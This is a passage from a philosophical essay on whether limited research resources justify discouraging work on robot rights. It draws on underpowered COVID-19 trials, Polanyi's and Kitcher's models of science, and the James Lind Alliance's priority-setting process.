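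Chalmers and Glasziou reached the figure by dividing research into four stages: choosing a question that matters to patients and doctors, designing a sound study that takes account of earlier evidence, publishing it in full, and reporting it in a usable form. They drew on earlier surveys to estimate that about half the value is lost at each stage after the choice of question. Of 100 studies, then, about 50 have a sound design, about 25 of those are published, and 12 or 13 of those have a usable report.

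Multiplying the losses in this way assumes that the faults are independent. If the badly designed studies were also the ones that nobody published or reported properly, the total loss would be nearer 50 per cent. The surveys also covered only particular kinds of study, and applying their results to all medical research is a large extrapolation. The 85 per cent figure is therefore rough, though a loss of half would still be enormous.

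The calculation does not include any loss from choosing unimportant questions, so an unpublished cancer trial counts as waste but a sound, readable study of a trivial complaint does not. The figure is a reason for doctors to design their cancer studies better and publish the results, not to stop studying cancer.

Some research on robot rights has been wasteful in this way. Harris found that people writing about the topic often missed what lawyers had already published. Someone who spends a year working out an argument that has been in print since 1992 has wasted much of that year and should have searched the literature first. The historian should do the same, so the waste rule applies to careless work on any topic and gives no reason to avoid robot rights in particular.

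### Trials that use up patients

The doctor's trial is the strongest case for saying that scarcity can make research wrong. Its fault is low statistical power, meaning that it has a small chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Suppose that 20 per cent of patients with a disease die, and a new drug would prevent a quarter of those deaths. According to *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations*, a trial needs 906 patients in each treatment group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this. The median number that researchers planned to enrol in the randomised trials registered by 3 April 2020 was 134. With 134 patients in each group, a trial would have about a 19 per cent chance, so about four times in five it would miss a drug that saves many lives.

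Later American trials had similar trouble. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* cites Sacks and colleagues' study of 200 randomised trials, which found that late-phase trials of common treatments had less than a 25 per cent chance of detecting a drug that cut deaths by a fifth.

Small trials may also use up the patients a larger trial needs. Suppose a city's hospitals have 2,000 suitable patients. If all 2,000 patients join one trial of the drug described above, the trial has about an 84 per cent chance of detecting the benefit. If six trials of 268 patients come first, only 392 patients remain, and a trial of those patients has about a 26 per cent chance of detecting it.

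Between them, the seven small trials might test six other drugs. If each drug has a 10 per cent chance of working this well, the small trials would detect more useful drugs on average than the single large one. But they would also raise more false alarms, and doctors would have little idea which of the seven results to trust. At the usual threshold for significance, fewer than half of the drugs that seemed to work in the small trials would really work, compared with about four in five for the large trial.

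Something like this happened in 2020. That September Janet Woodcock, who led the American government's work on COVID-19 treatments, estimated that only about 6 per cent of trial arms would yield data that doctors could act on (Pink Sheet, *COVID-19 Should Force ‘Soul Searching’ Over Fragmented US Clinical Trials System*). By early 2021 her figure was 5 per cent of more than 400 trials worldwide (PharmTech, 2021). *Scientia pro bono humani generis* (James, Kimberly and colleagues, 2024) cites the count that Woodcock published with Kevin Bugin, and describes the 5 per cent as trials that were randomised or had sufficient power. In PharmTech's version the trials had to be both, which is more plausible because most of the early trials in another large count were randomised.

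That count comes from Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues (2022), in *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?*, who examined 500 trials that began in the first half of 2020. They checked whether each trial avoided repeating an earlier one, was well designed, and could recruit its patients in reasonable time. Of the 194 trials they could assess on all three points, 30 per cent passed. This is much higher than Woodcock's figure, partly because a trial could pass on recruitment by reaching its own target, however small. But the test was strict in requiring that neither patients nor doctors know who was getting the drug. Britain's RECOVERY trial did not meet this condition, although it showed in June 2020 that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, saves lives.

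*COVID-19 Lessons Learned* (2022), the Reagan-Udall Foundation's summary of a workshop held for the American drug regulator, concludes that, with some exceptions, the supply of patients and clinical capacity was depleted by the time larger and better trials were starting. Hutchinson and colleagues found that 70 per cent of trials with an American site could recruit as planned, compared with 82 per cent of the others, and suggest that American trials were competing for the same people. Woodcock called the situation "starvation in the midst of plenty", because big hospitals competed for patients while sick people elsewhere had no trial to join. So the shortage was of patients researchers could reach, and more trial sites would have eased it.

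The ethicists Alex John London and Jonathan Kimmelman had warned about this in April 2020. As Simmons (2020) reports in *COVID-19 Treatments*, they denied that a crisis excuses low standards and argued that urgency and scarcity increase researchers' responsibility to coordinate. They advised doctors to join large studies instead of starting small ones, and recommended master protocols, which test several treatments side by side. If each treatment group and each comparison group needs 906 patients, testing two drugs in separate trials takes 3,624 people, while a single trial with a shared comparison group takes 2,718.

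Halpern, Karlawish and Berlin (2002) had gone further in *The continuing unethical conduct of underpowered clinical trials*, which allows such trials in only two cases. One is a small trial for a rare disease, if the researchers have arranged in advance to combine its results with those of similar trials. The other is an early drug or device trial that is large enough for some other defined purpose, such as checking a dose. In both cases, the researchers must tell volunteers that taking part may help future patients only indirectly.

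Combining results matters because seven trials of 268 patients that test the same drug together have 938 patients in each arm, which is enough. According to CTSpedia, Edwards and colleagues defended small trials on these grounds in a 1997 paper, provided that later researchers can get the results. But the trials have to measure similar things. Hutchinson and colleagues report that in 2020, 63 trials differed from an earlier one only in their main outcome. For instance, some measured the time until patients died, and others the proportion who died.

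Part of Halpern, Karlawish and Berlin's objection would apply even if patients were not scarce. People often volunteer for trials to help others, and a researcher who lets them believe that a hopeless trial will help has misled them.

A dispute about face masks separates the two objections more clearly. The Danish trial DANMASK-19 had too few participants for a firm conclusion. Fretheim (2021) defended it in *COVID-19: underpowered randomised trials, or no randomised trials?*, arguing that in public health the choice is often between a small trial and none. If so, the small trial takes no participants from a better one. Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2021), in *Much ado about something*, answered that doing nothing is often better. The trial randomised messages about masks rather than mask-wearing, and did not measure whether masks protect other people, so they thought it could not inform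 any decision and was likely to mislead. They also mention opportunity costs, noting that research resources are often not zero-sum but always limited. However, their main complaints would apply even if the trial had used no resources.

The doctor's trial is wrong on grounds of scarcity because it uses up patients whom a better trial needs and is unlikely to show whether the drug works. Both conditions matter, since a large trial also uses up patients but produces an answer. If nobody else wants the patients, a small trial may still be pointless or misleading, but it doesn't take them from a better one.

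The prior-claim rule explains this well. The organisers of the large trial fairly clearly have the stronger claim, because they and the doctor both want to know what helps people with the disease, and the large trial will serve that aim better. We can see this without ranking one topic above another.

### Whether a philosophy paper does the same

A paper on robot rights hardly competes with other work in this way. The philosopher who writes it uses her own time, and a colleague who works on human rights can still use the same books and arguments. Journal space is a little more like a supply of patients, since an editor who accepts her paper may have to reject another, and the two papers may need the same referees. But the loss is less permanent than when a patient dies and can't join another trial, because the rejected paper can be sent to another journal.

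Her chance of an informative result is harder to judge. If she hopes to settle whether a machine can feel pain, she will almost certainly fail. The reader who compared discussions of robots to solved crosswords had a point about papers that invent the facts they need. A narrower paper can do better. *Improving Trial Informativeness* (Prowse, Treweek and colleagues, 2025) lists five conditions for an informative trial: an important question, a suitable design, a realistic plan, honest conduct and full reporting. A paper on whether electronic persons would let manufacturers escape liability can meet the last four quite easily. Lawmakers have already had reason to ask that question, which suggests it meets the first as well.

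So some papers on robot rights may offer as little chance of learning anything as the doctor had, but they don't use up a nearly exhausted resource that somebody else needs. The two sides also don't share an aim here. A critic who says that human-rights research has the stronger claim on the philosopher's month has to first rank the topics, then explain why a higher rank gives anyone a claim on her time.

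Other uses of the subject are more like the doctor's trial. Suppose a parliamentary committee has two days left to hear evidence on a bill about hiring software, and some members want to spend both on the rights of androids. The committee can't get those days back, and it would learn nothing about the bill from the testimony. Scarcity would be a good reason to object to spending the two days this way, but not to the philosopher's continuing to write about the subject.

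### Open to criticism or forbidden

Critics can fault research without relying on any of these rules. DiMarco and Khalifa start their account of pursuit-worthiness from criticism. They hold that norms for asking and answering questions govern every pursuit, and that criticism arises when somebody breaks those norms. They call this the apokritic model, after a Greek word for answering, and illustrate it with grant review, neuroscience and sociology.

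Applied to robots, the model helps distinguish several complaints about research. A researcher who asks which rights robots have, before anyone has shown that they could have any, may be asking a question with no true answer. One who tries to find out whether a chatbot suffers by asking it is using a method that probably can't answer the question. One who ignores her critics has not defended her answer. These are real faults, and identifying them shows the researcher how to improve, by rewording the question, finding a better method or replying to her critics. DiMarco and Khalifa consider this guidance an advantage of their model.

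To turn a criticism into a prohibition, a critic would have to show that nobody can repair the fault, or that it outweighs everything in the work's favour. A criticism also applies to a particular piece of work, while the abstention claim covers papers that nobody has written yet. The objection that one paper on robot rights assumes machines suffer doesn't apply to another paper that asks how anyone could tell whether they do.

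A critic might restate the maximising rule by arguing that, because every pursuit uses resources, nobody should ask a question when a more valuable one is available. The historian would routinely break that norm.

### Worthless science

Molinari's category of worthless science might seem to give critics what they need, since it applies to whole lines of inquiry. Kitcher had claimed that science is by nature significant, and Molinari thinks philosophers have accepted this too readily. He distinguishes a research programme's internal aims, what it is trying to find out, from its external aims, benefits for people outside the discipline. In his view, a programme is worthless if it has a small community, little overlap with other scientists' aims and few achievable external aims. His two main examples are speculative exploratory modelling and classification that refers only to itself.

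Research on robot rights doesn't seem to meet Molinari's three conditions. Karthikeyan and Boudourides counted thousands of publications on the subject, so its community is probably not tiny. Its aims overlap with those of people who study animals, the law and patients with severe brain injuries. It also has external aims, such as helping a legislature decide whether to recognise electronic persons. This doesn't prove that the research is valuable, because a line of inquiry might be worthless without meeting the conditions. Part of the subject might also meet all three, for instance if four people spent their careers classifying the rights of imaginary androids and cited only each other.

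The conditions are also hard to apply in advance. In 1980, most doctors would have said that research on the bacterial theory of ulcers could not lead to a cure. Feyerabend's followers might conclude that all pursuits are equivalent, because nobody can tell in advance which are better. Molinari replies that this principle leads to absurd advice. He is probably right, since few people would want a funder to choose by lot between a malaria vaccine and a catalogue of android rights. But doctors in 1980 could have rejected the principle and still misjudged the bacterial theory.

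Another weakness of the category as an argument from scarcity is that the smaller a research community is, the less anyone gains by closing it down. Stopping the four people with the androids would free only four people's time. Molinari himself recommends milder remedies, namely "offsetting arrangements" and better-structured collaboration between disciplines. He thinks these could reduce worthless research while leaving room for many kinds of inquiry. For example, a university could pay the four to spend part of each year with lawyers who are drafting rules for household robots.

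## Who is entitled to set research priorities

Suppose a critic is right that research on robot rights deserves less effort than research on biased software. In response, a philosopher could drop her own work on robot rights, a colleague could criticise her for continuing, a foundation could refuse her a grant, or an editor could turn down her paper. These acts need very different justifications.

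She hardly needs one to change her own topic, because if she has misjudged the ranking, somebody else can still take up the question. Academic freedom lets scholars choose their questions and publish their answers without punishment by the state or their employer, so it protects her whether she drops robots or keeps studying them. But a university that hired her to run a project on hiring software can insist that she run it.

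Her colleague needs good reasons to criticize her work but no special authority, and academic freedom protects his criticism as much as her work. Birhane and van Dijk's papers are examples of such criticism. In *Research in AI has Implications for Society*, Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga (2021) reject the argument that scarce attention is a reason not to pursue some research, but they still hold that ethicists are free to condemn any research they choose.

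Criticism can nevertheless stop research that nobody has forbidden. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) describes interviews that the sociologist Joanna Kempner and her colleagues conducted in 2002 and 2003 with 41 researchers at prestigious American universities. The researchers said that unwritten rules held back their work more often than official ones, and that they had learned these rules when somebody attacked them or a colleague. One would not work with primates for fear of animal-rights activists, and others told of colleagues who had received razor blades in the post. Several drug and alcohol researchers were very unwilling to study measures such as handing out clean needles, because it might cause controversy. Kempner chose her fields to find a range of experiences, so we can't infer from the interviews how common this is. But a critic who only wants a debate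 may frighten people away from a topic, especially if he also sits on hiring committees.

A foundation that can't fund everyone may refuse a grant solely because the topic ranks low, provided it applies published criteria, such as Weinberg's, to all applicants. Academic freedom doesn't entitle anyone to a particular grant. Refusals are more worrying when every funder uses the same ranking, because a scientist who needs a laboratory then can't work on a low-ranked topic at all, though a philosopher with a salary and a library still can.

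Of those who might set research priorities, journal editors need the strongest justification. They can reject a paper because it is unsound or outside the journal's scope, and they can choose the better of two papers for the last available space. But rejecting a sound and suitable paper because its author should have worked on something else saves only some referees' time and a few pages, since the author has already done the work. The only other thing the rejection can do is discourage people from writing similar papers, which makes it a penalty for choosing the wrong subject.

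In 2020 opponents of a paper on predicting criminality from photographs of faces wrote an open letter urging the publisher Springer Nature to withdraw its offer to publish. They argued that the research was unsound and that such technology harms people. Springer Nature then said it would not publish the paper. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga object that the campaign suppressed the work before anyone could properly evaluate it. The researchers' university cited the value of "academic freedom and unfettered curiosity". The opponents did not argue that the researchers' time was scarce. If the method was unsound, referees could have rejected the paper on that ground alone.

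### Polanyi's republic of science

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, argues that no central body should set priorities for science. He compares scientists to helpers who must finish a huge jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If each works alone on a share of the pieces, few will fit together. If each works alone on a full set of copies, the group will do little better than its best member. The helpers do best when they work in sight of each other, so that whenever one fits a piece, the others look for the next step it makes possible. A supervisor who told everyone which piece to try would limit the group to the steps he could see himself.

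Polanyi thought that scientists coordinate their work by reading and responding to each other's published results, which he called coordination by mutual adjustment. He argued that central direction fails because nobody understands more than a tiny part of science, and because each discovery changes which step is worth taking next. Someone already working on a related problem is usually best placed to see that step.

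He added that nobody can foresee the uses of research. In January 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC radio programme about the technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, then forty years old. Neither could think of any. Within months the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing energy in accordance with Einstein's equation.

Researchers still may not do whatever they like at public expense. In Polanyi's republic, scientists judge work in their own and neighbouring specialities, and these overlapping judgements link fields as distant as astronomy and medicine. Together the judgements form what he calls scientific opinion, which determines appointments, grants and publication and favours work that is plausible, scientifically valuable and original. Polanyi wanted grants cut wherever they produced little of scientific merit. He accepted that few laboratories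 would admit a student of extrasensory perception, and that scientists would sometimes suppress good work by mistake. So the philosopher of robots could be refused a grant, a post or publication, but her peers would decide, and they would judge the quality of her work rather than how badly society needed it.

Polanyi had seen an attempt at central planning. In 1945 the physicist Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects on behalf of the committee that funded British universities. Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. A year later the Society sent the universities seven recommendations for new schools of research. The chemists had recommended a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester ever showed this to Polanyi, a professor of chemistry there. He preferred the approach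 of Manchester's physicists, who had hired the most eminent candidate whatever he worked on. In about thirty years this had brought them Schuster, Rutherford, Bragg and Blackett, each from a field that was rare at the time.

One unsuccessful committee is weak evidence for Polanyi's claim that central authority *cannot* improve on scientists' own choices. The bomb is also an awkward example, since a government closely directed the final stage of that work. Polanyi exempts emergencies and research in industrial and government laboratories, but those are large exceptions. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously but thinks his main conclusions should be more moderate.

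The jigsaw analogy also has a more serious problem: it assumes that all the helpers want to complete the same picture. Through mutual adjustment, researchers can learn which gap they could fill next, but not who needs it filled. If none of them cares about the people who label data for AI companies, questions about those workers may go unstudied however well everyone cooperates.

Polanyi would answer that science cannot be steered towards public benefit because its benefits are unpredictable. That is a good answer for relativity in 1905, but a poor one for a study of whether a hiring tool marks down women, because it is easy to predict who would use the results.

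### Kitcher's well-ordered science

Kitcher's model of the chemists left open how a society should divide research among different fields. He later proposed an ideal that he called well-ordered science. Issues in Science and Technology's *Science’s Social Responsibility*, a review of his work, sets out the deliberation he had in mind:

1. People with different preferences meet, learn what research might achieve and what earlier decisions have already settled, and revise their preferences. They respect what the others want and aim for consensus.
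2. They choose the issues they would like research to address, and decide how much weight each should have.
3. Impartial experts estimate the chances that research will deliver the desired outcomes.
4. A disinterested arbitrator uses the weights and the estimates to draw up several possible research agendas.
5. The deliberators vote for the agenda that best reflects the wishes of the community.

Nobody actually has to hold this meeting. Science is well ordered if the decisions people really make match those the meeting would have reached.

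That answers Polanyi's difficulty about the empty corner, because data labellers would be among the deliberators. It also leaves scientists to judge what research can deliver, which is what they do best. But nobody knows what the deliberators would decide. They might give 99 per cent of the money for AI ethics to work on bias and 1 per cent to work on robots' moral status, or they might not fund the work on moral status at all. Larroulet Philippi (2018), in *Well-Ordered Science*, argues that Kitcher has therefore not given us a benchmark for judging real agendas.

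Kitcher replies that critics should not confuse an ideal with the means of reaching it. A doctor can aim at a patient's health before she knows which treatment will restore it. Larroulet Philippi thinks this reply does not solve the problem, because Kitcher defines the ideal as the outcome of a hypothetical procedure. The doctor can take the patient's temperature to see whether he is getting better, but we have no comparable way to tell whether last year's research budget was closer to the ideal than this year's.

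The ideal can still help us find faults. A panel on asthma research without a single person who has asthma departs from Kitcher's description, as does one whose experts own shares in an inhaler company, and we can see this without knowing how the perfect panel would have voted. But Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that neither Kitcher's own arguments nor the traditional arguments for democracy justify measuring science against an imaginary vote. *Commercialization and the limits of well ordered science* argues that Kitcher takes too little account of how commercial science has become. A company's shareholders have little reason to care what the deliberators would have wanted its laboratory to study.

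Kitcher wants the deliberators to represent everyone whom research affects, which raises the question of whether robots should be represented. People who study robot rights are trying to work out, among other things, whether a machine could ever be affected in the relevant sense. A trustee could speak for possible future machines, as somebody might for infants or animals, but the organisers would first have to decide whether such machines could be affected in that sense.

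### Leaving the decision to politics

Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga want a division of labour in which scientists investigate, ethicists evaluate what the scientists do, and elected politicians decide which fields to encourage and how people may use the results. They also think politicians should restrict some research directly, such as work on dangerous viruses.

They apply this to the charge that research on robot rights is a distraction. As they state it, the argument from scarcity concludes that nobody should do research that detracts from fighting the worst ethical problem. They accept that scientific work and public attention are scarce, but reject this conclusion and the assumption that we can rank ethical problems at all. People disagree about which problems are most pressing, much as they disagree about religion, so no such ranking can guide science policy unless somebody uses political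 power to impose it.

Disagreement about a ranking of the world's problems bears on who may enforce it, because even someone who has worked out the correct order needs some right to make other people follow it. Disagreement doesn't show that the ranking is false, since people also disagree about vaccines and some of them are wrong. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga are not entirely fair to their example, Birhane and van Dijk. The passages Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga quote urge moral philosophers to change the subject, which their own scheme allows ethicists to do. None of those passages asks a funder or a journal to suppress anything.

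In an essay for OpenGlobalRights, the political scientist Joshua Gellers calls the critics' economic approach to inquiry "inaccurate at best and elitist at worst". He would rather have the public set research priorities, ideally through democratic deliberation, because decisions made that way are more legitimate. He also suspects that attempts at gatekeeping reveal more about the gatekeeper's biases than about the topic.

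Researchers' hours and grants are limited, so it is too strong to call the appeal to scarce attention inaccurate. It is fair to call a professor elitist if he expects a whole field to follow his own ranking of priorities. The word is less fair to Birhane and van Dijk, who want ethicists to start from the lives of the people whom technology hurts most. A philosopher who draws a public salary and studies whatever she finds interesting hasn't consulted the public either.

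Politicians can make disastrous choices, which is the obvious objection to political control. Polanyi mentions that the Soviet Union stopped research in genetics for twenty-five years. Democracies have milder versions of the problem. For example, the people harmed by biased software may be too few to win elections.

Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga give a partial answer: politics may encourage research in some fields while scientists stay free to work in the others. Under that rule, a parliament could triple the budget for studying bias but could not forbid anyone to write about robots. The rule protects scientists less in expensive subjects, since a geneticist whose government withdraws all funding is still legally free to do research but has no laboratory. But voters can at least remove a government that neglects an important subject, and they have no such power over the referees who run Polanyi's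 republic.

### Agendas that nobody announced

The critics of robot-rights research can fairly reply that research already has priorities, so serious objections to Polanyi, Kitcher and the politicians don't make it safest to let nobody set them. Frickel and colleagues use the term "undone science" for research that social movements and other civic groups think would benefit society broadly, but that researchers and funders have ignored or left unfinished. They argue that elites set the agendas of both public and private funders, and that research has become more complex and expensive, so it tends to follow the interests of privileged groups. They stress that this is "only a tendency", since funders differ, elites disagree with each other, and some projects need no outside money.

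One of their cases concerns people in Louisiana who lived beside refineries and chemical plants and suspected that the fumes were making them ill. To get a general picture of the air, regulators collected 24-hour samples every sixth day. The residents used cheap devices called buckets, which collect air over a few minutes, and sampled when a plant had an accident or was burning off gas. In 2001 activists reported benzene near one refinery at 29 times the legal limit. Officials rejected such comparisons because the state's limits applied to averages over eight hours or a year.

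The officials were right about the limits, but the residents wanted to know how short bursts of pollution affected their health, which don't show up in averages. In the town of Norco, Shell began an extensive monitoring programme after residents published their own samples, but it too was designed to measure long-term averages. The standard method of measurement had made brief exposures a low priority without anyone announcing it.

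Grant committees, companies and donors already rank research topics, so a philosopher who says that nobody may rank them leaves those rankings in place. Frickel and colleagues also treat demands for *less* research as an ordinary part of the contest over priorities. Civic groups argue that a line of inquiry deserves less attention because further work would bring society diminishing returns, or because the knowledge is dangerous or not worth having. Critics of robot-rights research likewise argue that the field deserves less attention, and calling them gatekeepers does not answer that argument.

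The idea of undone science doesn't settle whose priorities should win, though. Karthikeyan and Boudourides count far more grants for research on bias than for research on robots' moral status, so funders do not seem to be neglecting bias for the sake of robots, although companies' internal spending may be different. Supporters of robot rights could also call their own subject undone, since the Sentience Institute, a civic group where Harris works, thinks the world neglects it. Frickel and colleagues acknowledge that one group may see a subject as undone while another sees it as not worth knowing about, so someone still has to weigh the two subjects against each other.

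### How the James Lind Alliance chooses ten questions

British medicine has a procedure for making such comparisons in public, described in a guidebook by the James Lind Alliance (2021), a non-profit initiative founded in 2004. The Alliance thought drug companies and researchers had largely decided what medicine studied, and that patients and the people treating them had little say. It therefore helps patients, carers and clinicians form "priority setting partnerships", each covering one condition or area of care. The first to finish, in 2007, was on asthma. Crocker, Moore and colleagues (2024) report in *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom* that there have been more than 150.

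A partnership takes between a year and eighteen months to reach its list:

1. A steering group of patients, carers and clinicians agrees on the scope, with an independent adviser in the chair.
2. A survey asks patients, carers and clinicians what they would like research to find out.
3. An information specialist removes answers that fall outside the scope, groups the rest and rewrites them as clear questions. The specialist then checks each question against existing evidence, and the partnership drops those that reliable studies have already answered.
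4. A second survey reduces the remaining questions, typically 40 to 70 of them, to a shortlist of 20 to 30.
5. At a workshop, small groups discuss the shortlist and rank it. Everyone reviews the results together, the small groups rank the questions again, and the whole meeting settles the top ten.
6. The partnership publishes its results and takes them to researchers and funders.

Researchers who are not also clinicians, patients or carers may advise but not vote, and drug companies may not take part in setting the priorities. The process is nearly the reverse of Polanyi's republic, where researchers' opinions of each other's work decide everything. It is closer to Kitcher's meeting, since people with different needs listen to one another before they choose. But it has no panel of experts like his to estimate whether research would succeed, so a question can reach the top ten because people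 badly want it answered, even if nobody knows how to answer it.

Giving patients a definite task seems to matter. Sahra Gibbon interviewed supporters and staff of a British breast cancer charity for another study that Frickel and colleagues report. Very few of the women who supported the charity saw influencing research as part of their role, and one doubted that laypeople could help much in choosing what to study. The Alliance asks people only what they need to know and cannot find out, a question that patients can often answer better than scientists.

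Jongsma, van Seventer and colleagues (2020), in *Recommendations from a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership*, interviewed people about one partnership and concluded that uncertainties in how a partnership runs the process may influence its top ten priorities. Whether patients get a partnership at all depends partly on money. Britain's National Institute for Health Research pays for the Alliance's central staff but not normally for the partnerships, so patients with a rare disease and no wealthy charity may never get one.

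The Alliance ranks questions and removes those that belong to another subject or have already been answered, but it does not exclude any for being unimportant. A partnership usually publishes its whole shortlist, so a researcher can look up the question ranked eleventh, and any funder can pay for it. Critics of robot-rights research want to compare one subject with another, but a partnership does not compare, for example, asthma with diabetes.

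Somebody could set up a similar partnership for the ethics of AI, with data labellers, wheelchair users, defendants whom software had misjudged, and their lawyers. Its top ten priorities might well leave out robot rights. A philosopher who works on robot rights could then expect little money from any funder that adopted the list, but she would still be free to write her paper, and journals would have no new reason to reject it.
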